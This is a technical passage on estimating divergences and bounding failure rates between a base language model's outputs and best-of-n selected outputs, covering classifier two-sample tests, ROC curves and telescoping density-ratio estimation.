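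A worse classifier only lowers the bound. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the shortfall is exactly twice the classifier's excess error rate. A poor estimate of the density ratio can therefore still give a useful bound. The cross-entropy fit $5.7u^7$ is wrong by a factor of almost three at the top rank and cuts the ranking at 0.78 instead of 0.831. Its accuracy is still 0.881, which implies a TV of at least 0.76.

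Each held-out output is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so the accuracy has a binomial standard error. If a classifier gets 89% of 2,000 outputs right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.89\times0.11/2000} = 0.007$, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 0.876 to 0.904. The analyst can use the lower end to claim a TV of at least 0.75. The upper end doesn't limit TV, because a better classifier might exist.

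*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) constructs, for any score and any cut, an estimate that exceeds the true TV with at most a chosen probability. To use the simple binomial interval, the analyst has to fix the cut before looking at the held-out labels. The interval also describes only one trained classifier. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance of measured accuracy into a part from the finite test set, at most $1/(4n)$ for $n$ test samples, and a part from differences between training runs. Training ten classifiers and reporting the best result on the same test set would bias the bound upward.

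When the classes differ in size, the accuracy in the formula must be the average of the accuracies on the two classes. With 1,000 winners and 16,000 base outputs, a rule that labels every output "base" is 94% accurate overall, but its average accuracy across the two classes is 50%.

### The classifier two-sample test

Analysts often want to know first whether selection changed the distribution at all. Statisticians call this the *two-sample problem*. The *null hypothesis* is that both samples come from the same distribution, and a test's *power* is its probability of rejecting that hypothesis when it is false.

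Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn a classifier into such a test in five steps:

1. Label the two samples 0 and 1 and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compute how likely an accuracy at least that high would be if the two distributions were the same.

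Step 5 is simple because, under the null hypothesis, an output carries no information about its label, so any classifier has an even chance of labeling each test output correctly. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½, and for a large test set of size $n$ the accuracy is roughly normal with mean ½ and variance $1/(4n)$.

If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, the power is about

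$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - z/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $z = 1.645$ for a 5% false-alarm rate. Best-of-16 is so large a shift that 13 test outputs are enough. Guessing gets ten or more of them right 4.6% of the time, and the optimal classifier does so 95% of the time.

Small shifts take far more data to detect. If a developer applies best-of-2 to a random tenth of requests, TV is 0.025 and the best possible accuracy is 0.5125. Even the optimal classifier then needs about 10,000 test outputs for 80% power.

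The formula also shows the trade-off in splitting the data. A larger training set usually raises $\epsilon$ but leaves a smaller $n$. Simple classifiers need less training data but miss complicated differences. Lopez-Paz and Oquab mostly used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and saw no significant gain from more flexible ones.

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, asked what this indirect route costs compared with the best possible test. They studied two Gaussians that differ only in their means, with a linear classifier trained on half the data. The accuracy test loses only a constant factor, even in high dimensions. Their expressions imply that it needs about 2.5 times as many samples when the difference is faint. (They double the variance of the held-out error by mistake. With the correct variance the factor is $\sqrt\pi$,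 or about 1.8.)

Accuracy discards information because it counts a barely correct prediction the same as a confident correct one. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, instead use the average log-odds over selected outputs, which is the plug-in estimate of KL. To see what values arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and recompute the average. Overfitting inflates the shuffled values too, so the comparison is fair even without a held-out set. In their simulations, this test had more power than accuracy tests with the same kind of classifier. They prove that it is asymptotically the most powerful test if the estimated probabilities converge everywhere to the true ones, a condition they call "somewhat strong and artificial".

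*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) covers the case where the classifier is poor. It converts the classifier's scores into p-values that are exact for any sample size, even if the classifier is biased or overfitted, and shows that the test's power falls gradually as the classifier gets worse. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) adapts the classifier test to very unequal samples, which best-of-n logs tend to produce.

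These tests assume that the analyst looks at the data once. Someone who adds outputs and retests until the p-value drops below 0.05 will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, describe a sequential test by Lhéritier and Cazals that allows continuous checking. Before seeing each new label, a classifier trained on the earlier outputs predicts it. The analyst keeps a running product of

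$$\frac{\text{prior probability of the label}}{\text{probability the classifier gave it}}$$

and rejects the null hypothesis once the product falls to 0.05. If the distributions are the same, the product ever falls that low with probability at most 5%.

With balanced classes and the optimal classifier, each output lowers the logarithm of the product by an average of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For best-of-16 this divergence is 0.42 nats, so an optimal classifier that is already trained would need about eight outputs to bring the product down to 0.05.

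### Whether they differ and by how much

A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the size of the sample. In the example with 13 test outputs, best-of-16 can give a p-value of 0.046. With a million test outputs, applying best-of-2 to a tenth of requests gives an accuracy about 25 standard errors above chance and a p-value of practically zero, although no property of the outputs changed in frequency by more than 2.5 percentage points.

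To show that a shift is larger than some tolerance $\delta$, the analyst can test whether accuracy exceeds $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{2}$ instead of ½. If TV is at most $\delta$, no classifier's true accuracy can exceed this threshold. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) also includes a tolerance in its hypothesis, but it uses ranks of scores instead of accuracy. Failing to reject either hypothesis is not evidence that the shift is small, since the classifier may have missed a large one.

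A classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting an unimportant difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained image generators of very different quality and tested whether classifiers could tell their images from real photographs using raw pixels. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate for every generator because all of them left faint checkerboard patterns. This accuracy correctly showed that the distributions barely overlapped, but it was useless for ranking the generators. Replacing the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs produced scores that distinguished the generators.

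### The ROC curve and the Neyman–Pearson lemma

Accuracy uses only one cut of the ranking. The *ROC curve* plots, for every cut, the fraction of selected outputs above the cut (the *true-positive rate*) against the fraction of base outputs above it (the *false-positive rate*). A classifier that guesses at random gives the diagonal. The curve depends only on the order of the scores.

In best-of-16, a fraction $a$ of base outputs have ranks above $1-a$. A winner falls below that rank with probability $(1-a)^{16}$, so the optimal curve is

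$$g(a) = 1-(1-a)^{16}$$

The top 1% of base outputs covers 15% of winners, and the top 10% covers 81%.

The *Neyman–Pearson lemma* says that no other way of choosing outputs does better than ranking them by the density ratio. Let $A$ contain the outputs with $r(x) > t$, and let $B$ be any other set with no more probability than $A$ under the base. Every output in $A$ but not $B$ has a ratio above $t$, and every output in $B$ but not $A$ has a ratio of at most $t$. Therefore

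$$p(A)-p(B) \ge t\,\big[q(A)-q(B)\big] \ge 0$$

As *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains, sweeping $t$ through all values then traces the highest possible ROC curve.

The slope of the optimal curve at each point is the density ratio at that cut. For best-of-16, the slope starts at 16 and falls towards zero. The curve is furthest above the diagonal where the slope is 1, and the vertical gap there is TV. The KL divergence is $\int_0^1 g'(a)\ln g'(a)\,da$, and *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) shows how to express f-divergences through the error rates of the Neyman–Pearson tests. The optimal curve therefore determines every divergence discussed so far.

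A real classifier's ROC curve is never above the optimal one. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) proves that adding randomness to the optimal tests' decisions can reproduce any ROC curve. A low curve is therefore ambiguous, since a poor classifier on distant distributions can produce the same curve as an optimal one on close distributions.

Many reports give only the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random selected output scores higher than a random base output. That still gives a bound on TV. No point on the curve is more than TV above the diagonal, so the area is at most $1-(1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$, which rearranges to

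$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUC})}$$

The optimal AUC for best-of-16 is 16/17, or 0.941, and this implies a TV of at least 0.66.

### A KL bound from one threshold

A single point on the ROC curve also gives a lower bound on KL, by the same data-processing formula as for a verifier that marks solutions right or wrong. With true-positive rate $\eta$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \ge \eta\ln\frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}$$

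Cutting best-of-16 at rank 0.831 gives $\eta = 0.948$ and $\alpha = 0.169$, which yield a lower bound of 1.49 nats on the true KL divergence of 1.84 nats. A cut near rank 0.853 gives the largest bound, but the gain is only 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality, which uses only the accuracy, gives a weaker bound of $2\times0.779^2 = 1.21$ nats.

To put a confidence level on the bound, the analyst needs to estimate only two binomial proportions, because the bound does not require calibrated probabilities or averages of large ratios. With 1,000 held-out outputs of each kind, the lower end of the interval for $\eta$ is about 0.934 and the upper end for $\alpha$ is about 0.192, so the divergence is at least 1.31 nats with roughly 95% confidence. More cuts recover more of the divergence, as the ten-bin histogram did with 1.73 nats, but each bin has its own sampling error.

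### Carrying a failure rate from base to selected outputs

Suppose a developer has measured how often the base model fails in some way and wants an upper bound on the rate after selection. TV provides one, because no event's probability can rise by more than 0.779 under best-of-16. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 base outputs, this only guarantees a rate below 78%.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, use the whole optimal curve instead. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an event with probability $a$ under the base has probability at most $g(a)$ after selection. The same holds for the average of any metric between 0 and 1:

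$$\mathbb{E}_p[f(x)] \le g\big(\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big)$$

For best-of-16, a base failure rate of 0.0001 becomes at most $1-0.9999^{16} = 0.0016$, because the winner can fail only if at least one of the 16 draws fails. This bound holds for any score, with or without ties. The worst case occurs when the score ranks every failure above every success.

The table compares the curve with the most that an analyst could conclude from the KL divergence or TV alone.

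| Base failure rate | Limit from the curve | Limit from KL alone | Limit from TV alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A KL bound is loose for rare failures because it allows a few outputs to become thousands of times more common, while best-of-16 makes no output more than 16 times as likely.

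The curve also limits how much selection can reduce the frequency of a good property. Applying it to the absence of the property shows that a property present in 90% of base outputs remains in at least $0.9^{16}$, or 18.5%, of winners. This guarantee is weak, but a score that ranked every output without the property above every output with it would reduce the frequency to 18.5%.

### Estimating the curve

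Without a formula for the selection process, the analyst has to estimate the curve. When both models' log-probabilities are available, Kulynych and Asoodeh sample $n$ outputs from the base and sort them from largest to smallest density ratio. They then estimate $g(k/n)$ by dividing the sum of the first $k$ ratios by the sum of all $n$.

The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, to predict how often it would comply with harmful requests after a change in the software that runs it. When only the software changed, the bounds were fairly narrow, within 5 percentage points of the original rate on one benchmark. They were loose when the new version also stored the model's weights at lower precision.

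This method's guaranteed accuracy depends on the largest ratio, $B$. With probability $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\sqrt2\,B\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of base outputs. For $B = 16$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this bound is 0.43 at 95% confidence. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a failure rate of 0.0016.

Their second algorithm needs only samples. It starts with a family of functions $\mathcal F$, such as small decision trees, and a grid of positive numbers $\lambda$. For each $\lambda$ it searches the family for

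$$\hat h(\lambda) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big[\text{mean of } f \text{ over selected outputs} - \lambda\times\text{mean of } f \text{ over base outputs}\Big]$$

In practice this means training a classifier with the base samples weighted by $\lambda$. With exact averages, if a function in the family has base mean $a$, its mean after selection is at most $h(\lambda)+\lambda a$. Each $\lambda$ therefore gives a line on or above the curve, and the estimate at $a$ is the lowest line's value there. For best-of-16 and the family of all functions between 0 and 1, $\lambda = 1$ gives the TV bound $a+0.779$, and $\lambda = 16$ gives $16a$, which is the useful bound for rare failures.

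If the family is convex and the grid extends at least to $B$, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon_p + \lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon_q + \eta + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

with high probability. The first two terms are the sampling errors for selected and base outputs, which grow with the richness of the family. The third, $\eta$, is the largest distance from any $\lambda$ in the range to the nearest grid point, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far the search may miss the maximum. For families that are not convex, the lines may not reach down to the true curve, so the limit is looser but still valid.

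Kulynych and Asoodeh also give a certified version, which raises each line by its own possible error before taking the lowest. For best-of-16 with 10,000 samples of each kind, a perfect search and no allowance for the family's richness, a base failure rate of 0.0001 gives a certified limit of about 0.23 on the failure rate after selection. If someone can recognise the failure, counting it among the selected outputs gives a much tighter limit. Finding none in 10,000 selected outputs puts the rate below 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

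A weak classifier causes a more serious problem here than it did for TV. If the search misses the best function, $\hat h(\lambda)$ is too small and the line is too low. A lower bound on divergence remains valid when the estimate is too low, but an upper bound on failures does not. A classifier that has learned nothing gives the diagonal, which would imply that selection can't change any failure rate. One that uses only whether a best-of-16 output is in the top tenth gives a curve with an initial slope of 8.1 instead of 16, so it would bound the failure rate at 0.0008 when the true worst case is 0.0016.

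The estimated curve can therefore cover a failure only if some function in the family can express it and the search over that family is good. Both conditions are plausible in an example from Kulynych and Asoodeh, who compared census records with synthetic ones using decision trees of depth three over twelve yes-or-no features. They checked the limits on 2,042 demographic groups, and for rare groups these were much tighter than limits from a single largest gap. Failures in free text have no such short list of features, and a curve from a text classifier can't rule out an increase in a kind of failure that the classifier doesn't detect.

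## Large divergences: sample-size limits and intermediate distributions

Best-of-16 selection is a modest shift, with a KL divergence from the base of under 2 nats. About one in six base outputs ranks high enough that selection makes it more common. At 10 or 20 nats, almost no base output looks like a selected one, and classifier estimates get much worse and improve very slowly with more samples.

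### No guarantee above ln N

A procedure that computes a number $B$ from $N$ base samples is a *distribution-free lower bound* with confidence $1-\delta$ if, for every $p$ and $q$, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is at least $B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that for $N \ge 2$ any such procedure returns at most $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$, however large the true divergence is.

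With 10,000 base outputs, the limit is 9.2 nats. Guaranteeing 20 nats would take 485 million base outputs, and 50 nats would take about $5\times10^{21}$. The theorem holds even if the procedure knows $p$ exactly, so collecting more selected outputs doesn't raise the limit.

The proof compares the real base with a slightly contaminated one:

$$\tilde q(x) = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)q(x) + \frac1N\,p(x)$$

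1. No output is more than $N$ times as likely under $p$ as under $\tilde q$, because $\tilde q(x) \ge p(x)/N$. So $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\tilde q) \le \ln N$.
2. The procedure has to be valid for $\tilde q$ too. On samples from $\tilde q$, it therefore returns more than $\ln N$ with probability at most $\delta$.
3. To sample from $\tilde q$, flip a coin that chooses $p$ with probability $1/N$ and $q$ otherwise. All $N$ flips choose $q$ with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least ¼.
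4. When they all do, the data are ordinary samples from $q$. If the procedure exceeded $\ln N$ on samples from $q$ with probability above $4\delta$, it would exceed $\ln N$ on samples from $\tilde q$ with probability above $\delta$, which contradicts step 2.

With $N$ samples, we can't rule out a base that produces outputs like the selected ones once in every $N$ draws, and the divergence from such a base is at most $\ln N$. This result contradicted an earlier theorem by Belghazi and colleagues, under which a polynomial number of samples was enough for accurate neural estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a misapplied inequality in the earlier proof.

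The limit matters less to someone who runs the selection herself. A thousand winners of best-of-$n$ come from $1{,}000n$ base draws, and the logarithm of that number is $\ln n + 6.9$, well above the divergence of about $\ln n - 1$. An outsider with only 10,000 base outputs can't guarantee a divergence greater than that of best-of-27,000, even if the model she is testing is much further from the base.

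### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires $\tilde q$ to be a possible base distribution. An analyst who knows enough about $q$ to exclude $\tilde q$ can estimate the divergence from far fewer samples. For example, suppose that scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 before and after selection, and that selection raised the mean by 10. The KL divergence between the score distributions is then $10^2/2 = 50$ nats. With 10,000 scores from each side, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.014, which puts the estimated divergence within about 0.3 nats of the truth at 95% confidence. Far fewer than $5\times10^{21}$ samples suffice because the Gaussian assumption excludes $\tilde q$, since a Gaussian contaminated with another Gaussian is no longer Gaussian. If the assumption is wrong about the tails, the estimate may be off by tens of nats.

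The theorem also does not rule out estimates that come with no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one for mutual information, which they write as a difference of two entropies. They estimate each entropy with the cross-entropy of a fitted model. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. In their synthetic experiments, this estimate did better than the variational bounds.

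To apply the same idea to selection, an analyst could fit one language model to outputs from the selected distribution $p$ and another to outputs from the base distribution $q$, then average the difference in their log-probabilities over held-out selected outputs. Errors in the model of $p$ lower this estimate. Errors in the model of $q$ can raise or lower it, because the held-out selected outputs differ from that model's training data.

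### Exponential variance, even with the true ratio

Both variational bounds on KL average the ratio over base outputs. Song and Ermon showed how noisy that average is when an analyst already has the correct ratio:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\text{mean of } r \text{ over } n \text{ base samples}\big] \ge \frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}-1}{n}$$

The variance of $r$ under $q$ is $\mathbb{E}_p[r]-1$, the chi-squared divergence. Because the exponential is convex, $\mathbb{E}_p[r] = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\ln r}]$ is at least $e^{\mathbb{E}_p[\ln r]}$, where the exponent is the KL divergence in nats. The average of $r$ over $n$ independent base samples therefore has a variance of at least $(e^{\mathbb{E}_p[\ln r]}-1)/n$. With a million base samples, this bound is 0.02 at 10 nats and 485 at 20 nats. Since $r$ has a mean of 1 under $q$, the average is useless at 20 nats.

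Best-of-100,000 selection has a divergence of 10.5 nats from its base. With 1,000 base outputs, about nine runs in ten contain no base output ranked high enough to have a noticeable ratio. The mean ratio over the base outputs is then almost zero instead of 1, and the NWJ estimate is 11.5 nats. Occasionally a base output ranks at the very top, and the estimate drops as low as −88. The expected value of the estimate over all runs is still exactly 10.5.

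The plug-in estimate avoids this noise because it averages only $\ln r$, whose standard deviation under best-of-$n$ is below 1 for every $n$. But it requires the correct ratio, which is hard to learn.

Song and Ermon's remedy is to clip the ratios in the noisy term:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ln \hat r] - \ln \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{clip}(\hat r,\ e^{-\tau},\ e^{\tau})\big]$$

Clipping replaces any ratio above $e^\tau$ with $e^\tau$ and any below $e^{-\tau}$ with $e^{-\tau}$. At $\tau=0$ the second term is zero, which leaves the plug-in estimate, and a very large $\tau$ gives the Donsker–Varadhan estimate. Song and Ermon report a better trade-off between bias and variance on standard benchmarks.

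But the bias can be large. For best-of-100,000 with the correct ratio, $\tau = 5$ and a million base outputs, clipping reduces the standard error of the second term from about 0.22 to 0.07 nats. It also lowers the mean ratio from 1 to 0.018, because most of that mean came from ratios above $e^5 \approx 148$. This raises the estimate by 4.0 nats, to 14.5. With the correct ratio, clipping overstates the divergence by at most $\tau$, because the clipped mean is at least $e^{-\tau}$. The clipped estimate shouldn't be used as a lower bound, because it can exceed the true divergence.

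### The density chasm

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even if it estimates their density ratio poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) called this problem the *density chasm* in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, estimates from a single classifier became severely inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats.

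To show that a finite sample alone can cause this, they removed the other possible causes. Both distributions were one-dimensional Gaussians centred on zero, $p$ with standard deviation $10^{-6}$ and $q$ with standard deviation 1. The classifier had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, so they could find the best value by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting parameter was far from the true one. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

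This happens because a wide gap separates the two sets of samples. Nearly all samples from $p$ lie within 4 millionths of zero, while the nearest of 10,000 samples from $q$ is typically about 90 millionths away. The true ratio falls to 1 at 5 millionths from zero, but the classifier can switch from "selected" to "base" almost anywhere in the gap without misclassifying any samples.

The KL divergence in this example is only 13.3 nats, so the threshold of 20 is a rule of thumb. Problems can begin earlier.

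### Why an easy classification task says little about the ratio

If a classifier's logit is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on outputs whose correct probability is $D$, the expected cross-entropy rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,D(1-D)\,\varepsilon^2$$

The factor $D(1-D)$ is 0.25 when an output is equally likely to come from the selected or the base distribution. When the log-ratio is 10, the factor is 0.000045, so the same error in the logit raises the loss about 5,500 times less, and the training signal to correct it is correspondingly weak. Over a whole training set, a small uniform error in the logits raises the loss about 1,450 times less for best-of-100,000 than for best-of-16.

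If every selected output has a true log-ratio of 20 and a classifier gives it 10, the estimated divergence is half the true value. Correcting the error would lower the loss on each selected output by only 0.000045, which is too little to see on a training curve. Ordinary choices about when to stop training or how strongly to penalise large weights could then determine the estimate.

### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

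If the classification task is too easy, the analyst can replace it with several harder ones. Rhodes and colleagues place *intermediate distributions* $p_1,\dots,p_{m-1}$ between $p_0 = p$ and $p_m = q$ and use

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

When the density ratios between neighbouring distributions are multiplied, the intermediate densities cancel, leaving the ratio of the first distribution to the last. A separate classifier estimates each ratio from samples of the two neighbouring distributions, and the sum of the estimated log-ratios gives an estimate of the overall log-ratio. The classifiers share most of a neural network, with a small separate part for each ratio.

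The analyst only needs samples from the intermediate distributions. For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues randomly pair samples from the two end distributions and combine each pair as $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,x_0+\alpha x_m$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. For discrete data, they take some coordinates from one sample and the rest from the other.

On the narrow and wide Gaussians, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On 320-dimensional Gaussians, it accurately estimated a mutual information of 80 nats. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, using anywhere from 5 to 30 intermediate distributions gave nearly the same result.

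### Best-of-1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as links

Best-of-16 comes with natural intermediate distributions, best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-8. Best-of-$k$ gives rank $u$ the density $ku^{k-1}$, so the ratio of best-of-$2k$ to best-of-$k$ is

$$\frac{2k\,u^{2k-1}}{k\,u^{k-1}} = 2u^k$$

No link's ratio exceeds 2, so the optimal classifier for a link never outputs more than ⅔. The mean of $\ln u$ under best-of-$2k$ is $-1/(2k)$, so the KL divergence between neighbours is $\ln 2 - \tfrac12 \approx 0.193$ nats at every link. The variance of each link's ratio is ⅓, whereas for a single classifier the variance grows roughly as $n/2$.

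The four small divergences add up to 0.77 nats, less than half of the correct 1.835. The total divergence is an average over best-of-16 winners, so each link's log-ratio has to be averaged over those winners as well. The mean of $\ln u$ under best-of-16 is $-1/16$, and the link from $k$ to $2k$ contributes $\ln 2 - k/16$:

| Link | Ratio | Mean log-ratio under its own winners | Mean log-ratio under best-of-16 |
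|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | $2u$ | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| 2 to 4 | $2u^2$ | 0.193 | 0.568 |
| 4 to 8 | $2u^4$ | 0.193 | 0.443 |
| 8 to 16 | $2u^8$ | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Sum | $16u^{15}$ | 0.773 | 1.835 |

When the chain is used to score best-of-16 winners, only the last link's classifier has been trained on outputs of that kind. The first link's classifier was trained on base outputs and best-of-2 winners. About 15% of those samples rank in the top tenth of the base distribution, compared with 81% of best-of-16 winners.

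This mismatch between the averaging distribution and the ratio's numerator makes errors bigger. Suppose the first link's classifier learns only whether an output is in the top half of the ranking. With correct probabilities for each half, its ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. Under best-of-2, its mean log-ratio is 0.131 nats and the true value is 0.193, an error of 0.06. Under best-of-16, nearly every winner is in the top half, so its mean log-ratio is 0.405 nats and the true value is 0.631, an error of 0.23. Calibration also no longer rules out overstatement, because that argument requires averaging under the numerator distribution.

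With longer chains, the first link's classifier has less training data in the region where the final winners fall. Half of all best-of-1,024 winners fall above the 0.9993 quantile of the base distribution. If the first classifier trains on 1,000 base outputs and 1,000 best-of-2 winners, only about two of those samples will fall above that quantile. The true ratio between the best-of-2 and base distributions hardly changes there, so a smooth classifier would probably extrapolate well, but a flexible text classifier is less likely to.

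### One classifier for all the distributions

Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments, perhaps because the links shared parameters. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), a group that included all three telescoping authors, did find harm in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*. When they put three intermediate distributions between two well-separated Gaussians, each link's classifier was accurate on its own training distributions but inaccurate on samples from $p$ and $q$, and the combined ratio was wrong.

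Their multinomial method trains a single classifier to say which of all the distributions a sample came from. It gives each distribution $c$ a score $h_c(x)$ and predicts class $c$ with probability proportional to $\pi_c e^{h_c(x)}$, where $\pi_c$ is that class's share of the training data. At the optimum this probability equals the true one, which is proportional to $\pi_c p_c(x)$. Dividing the expressions for $p$ and $q$ gives

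$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = h_p(x) - h_q(x)$$

One wide intermediate distribution that overlaps both $p$ and $q$ can be enough, so a chain isn't necessary. The intermediate distributions don't appear in the final estimate. Every score is trained on samples from all the distributions, so the analyst never applies a classifier outside its training data.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on Gaussians with known divergences. All figures in the table are in nats, and the "shared features" column gives results for a method that first maps both distributions into a common space.

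| Data | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Shared features | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 14.9 | 203.3 |
| 1 dimension | 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 14.2 | 360.4 |
| 40 dimensions | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 13.9 | 120.0 |
| 320 dimensions | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 9.2 | 87.8 |
| 320 dimensions | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 10.5 | 217.1 |

The single classifier's estimates stay between 20 and 30 nats regardless of the true divergence, so an estimate in that range is reason to suspect that the true divergence is larger.

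The multinomial results don't contradict the $\ln N$ limit, even though the one-dimensional tests used only 100,000 samples and $\ln 100{,}000$ is 11.5, because the method's estimates come with no guarantee. Srivastava and colleagues say that the estimates can be too high or too low, and the one in the 40-dimensional test was 20 nats too high.

The method's accuracy also depends on how well the form of its scores matches the true log-ratio. In the first row of the table, $p$ is centred 20 standard deviations from the mean of $q$, so no sample from $q$ lands near it. The score for $q$ in that region is extrapolated from a quadratic curve, which works because the log-ratio of two Gaussians is exactly quadratic. The match doesn't have to be perfect. With the same quadratic scores and heavier-tailed Student-t distributions, the method estimated 49.0 nats when the true value was 51.3, and 113.5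 when it was 103.1. For language-model outputs, though, nobody knows a simple formula for the log-ratio that holds so far from the data.

### Infinitely many links

Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, took telescoping to its limit. Let $p_t$ move continuously from $q$ at $t=0$ to $p$ at $t=1$. As neighbouring distributions get closer, the sum over links becomes an integral:

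$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\ln p_t(x)\,dt$$

The integrand is the *time score*, the rate at which the log-probability of a fixed output changes along the path. For two distributions a small step $\Delta t$ apart, the best classifier outputs about $\tfrac12$ plus $\tfrac14\Delta t$ times the time score. Learning the time score therefore amounts to solving infinitely many classification tasks in which even the best classifier barely beats chance.

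A single network takes $x$ and $t$ and learns the score by least squares. The true score is unknown, but integration by parts turns the squared error into averages computable from samples. A standard numerical integrator then adds up the scores, so there is no need to train or run a separate classifier for each link.

For best-of-$k$, we can use $k$ itself as the path variable and let it run from 1 to 16. The log-density is $\ln k+(k-1)\ln u$. Its derivative with respect to $k$, the score, is $1/k+\ln u$, which integrates to the correct log-ratio, $\ln 16+15\ln u$. Under best-of-$k$, the mean of $\ln u$ is $-1/k$, so the score averages zero. On any path, the score at each point averages zero under the distribution at that point, because probabilities sum to 1. Under best-of-16, the score averages $1/k-1/16$, which integrates to the full 1.835 nats. The whole estimate therefore comes from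 evaluating the scores on outputs from a different distribution than the one they were trained on.

Choi and colleagues partly address this by letting $x$ move along with $t$, so that the network evaluates each score where the path has plenty of samples. They correct for the movement with the gradient of the log-density. The method requires continuous data, so for text it would have to work on embeddings.

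Choi and colleagues' time-score estimates matched the true mutual information of Gaussians with 40 to 320 dimensions and were more accurate than telescoping at every size. Models of handwritten digits are usually compared by bits per dimension, the average code length per pixel under the fitted model, where lower is better. With Gaussian noise as the starting distribution, a single classifier scored 1.96, telescoping 1.39 and the time-score method 1.33. Training still took longer when the distributions were further apart, and Choi and colleagues didn't know which path between them was best.

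### Faster time scores and the choice of path

Learning the time score is slow because the loss contains a derivative of the network, which each update must differentiate again. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by conditioning on the data point at the end of the path. Given that point, the path is Gaussian and its time score has a formula. A network trained by least squares to predict these conditional scores converges to the unconditional score, because the best least-squares prediction is their average over possible end points.

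On handwritten digits, a training step took 58 milliseconds instead of 347, and the model achieved 1.26 bits per dimension, compared with 1.30 in the paper's rerun of the older method. Only a version that learned a separate score for each coordinate worked on this task. The paper also warns against trusting bits per dimension too much, because a model built from an estimated ratio may have probabilities that don't sum to 1, which shifts the measure by an unknown constant.

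Yu and colleagues bound the error of the final density by the sum of two terms. One comes from integrating in a finite number of steps and shrinks as the steps get smaller. The other is the mean squared error of the time score, averaged at every $t$ over samples from the final distribution. Training minimises this error over samples from $p_t$ instead, which is the same mismatch as in the best-of-$k$ links.

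*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) aims to reduce computation by replacing the numerical integration with a partly analytic, single-step approximation, and *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) aims to choose a better path.

In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) study the mismatch that arises when a log-ratio is averaged under a third distribution, as in every best-of-$k$ link except the last. They point out that intermediate distributions make training easier but move the difficulty to the evaluation. They therefore bend the path of intermediate distributions so that it passes through the distribution used for evaluation. For a KL divergence, that distribution is already one end of the path, and their method keeps more of the path close to it.

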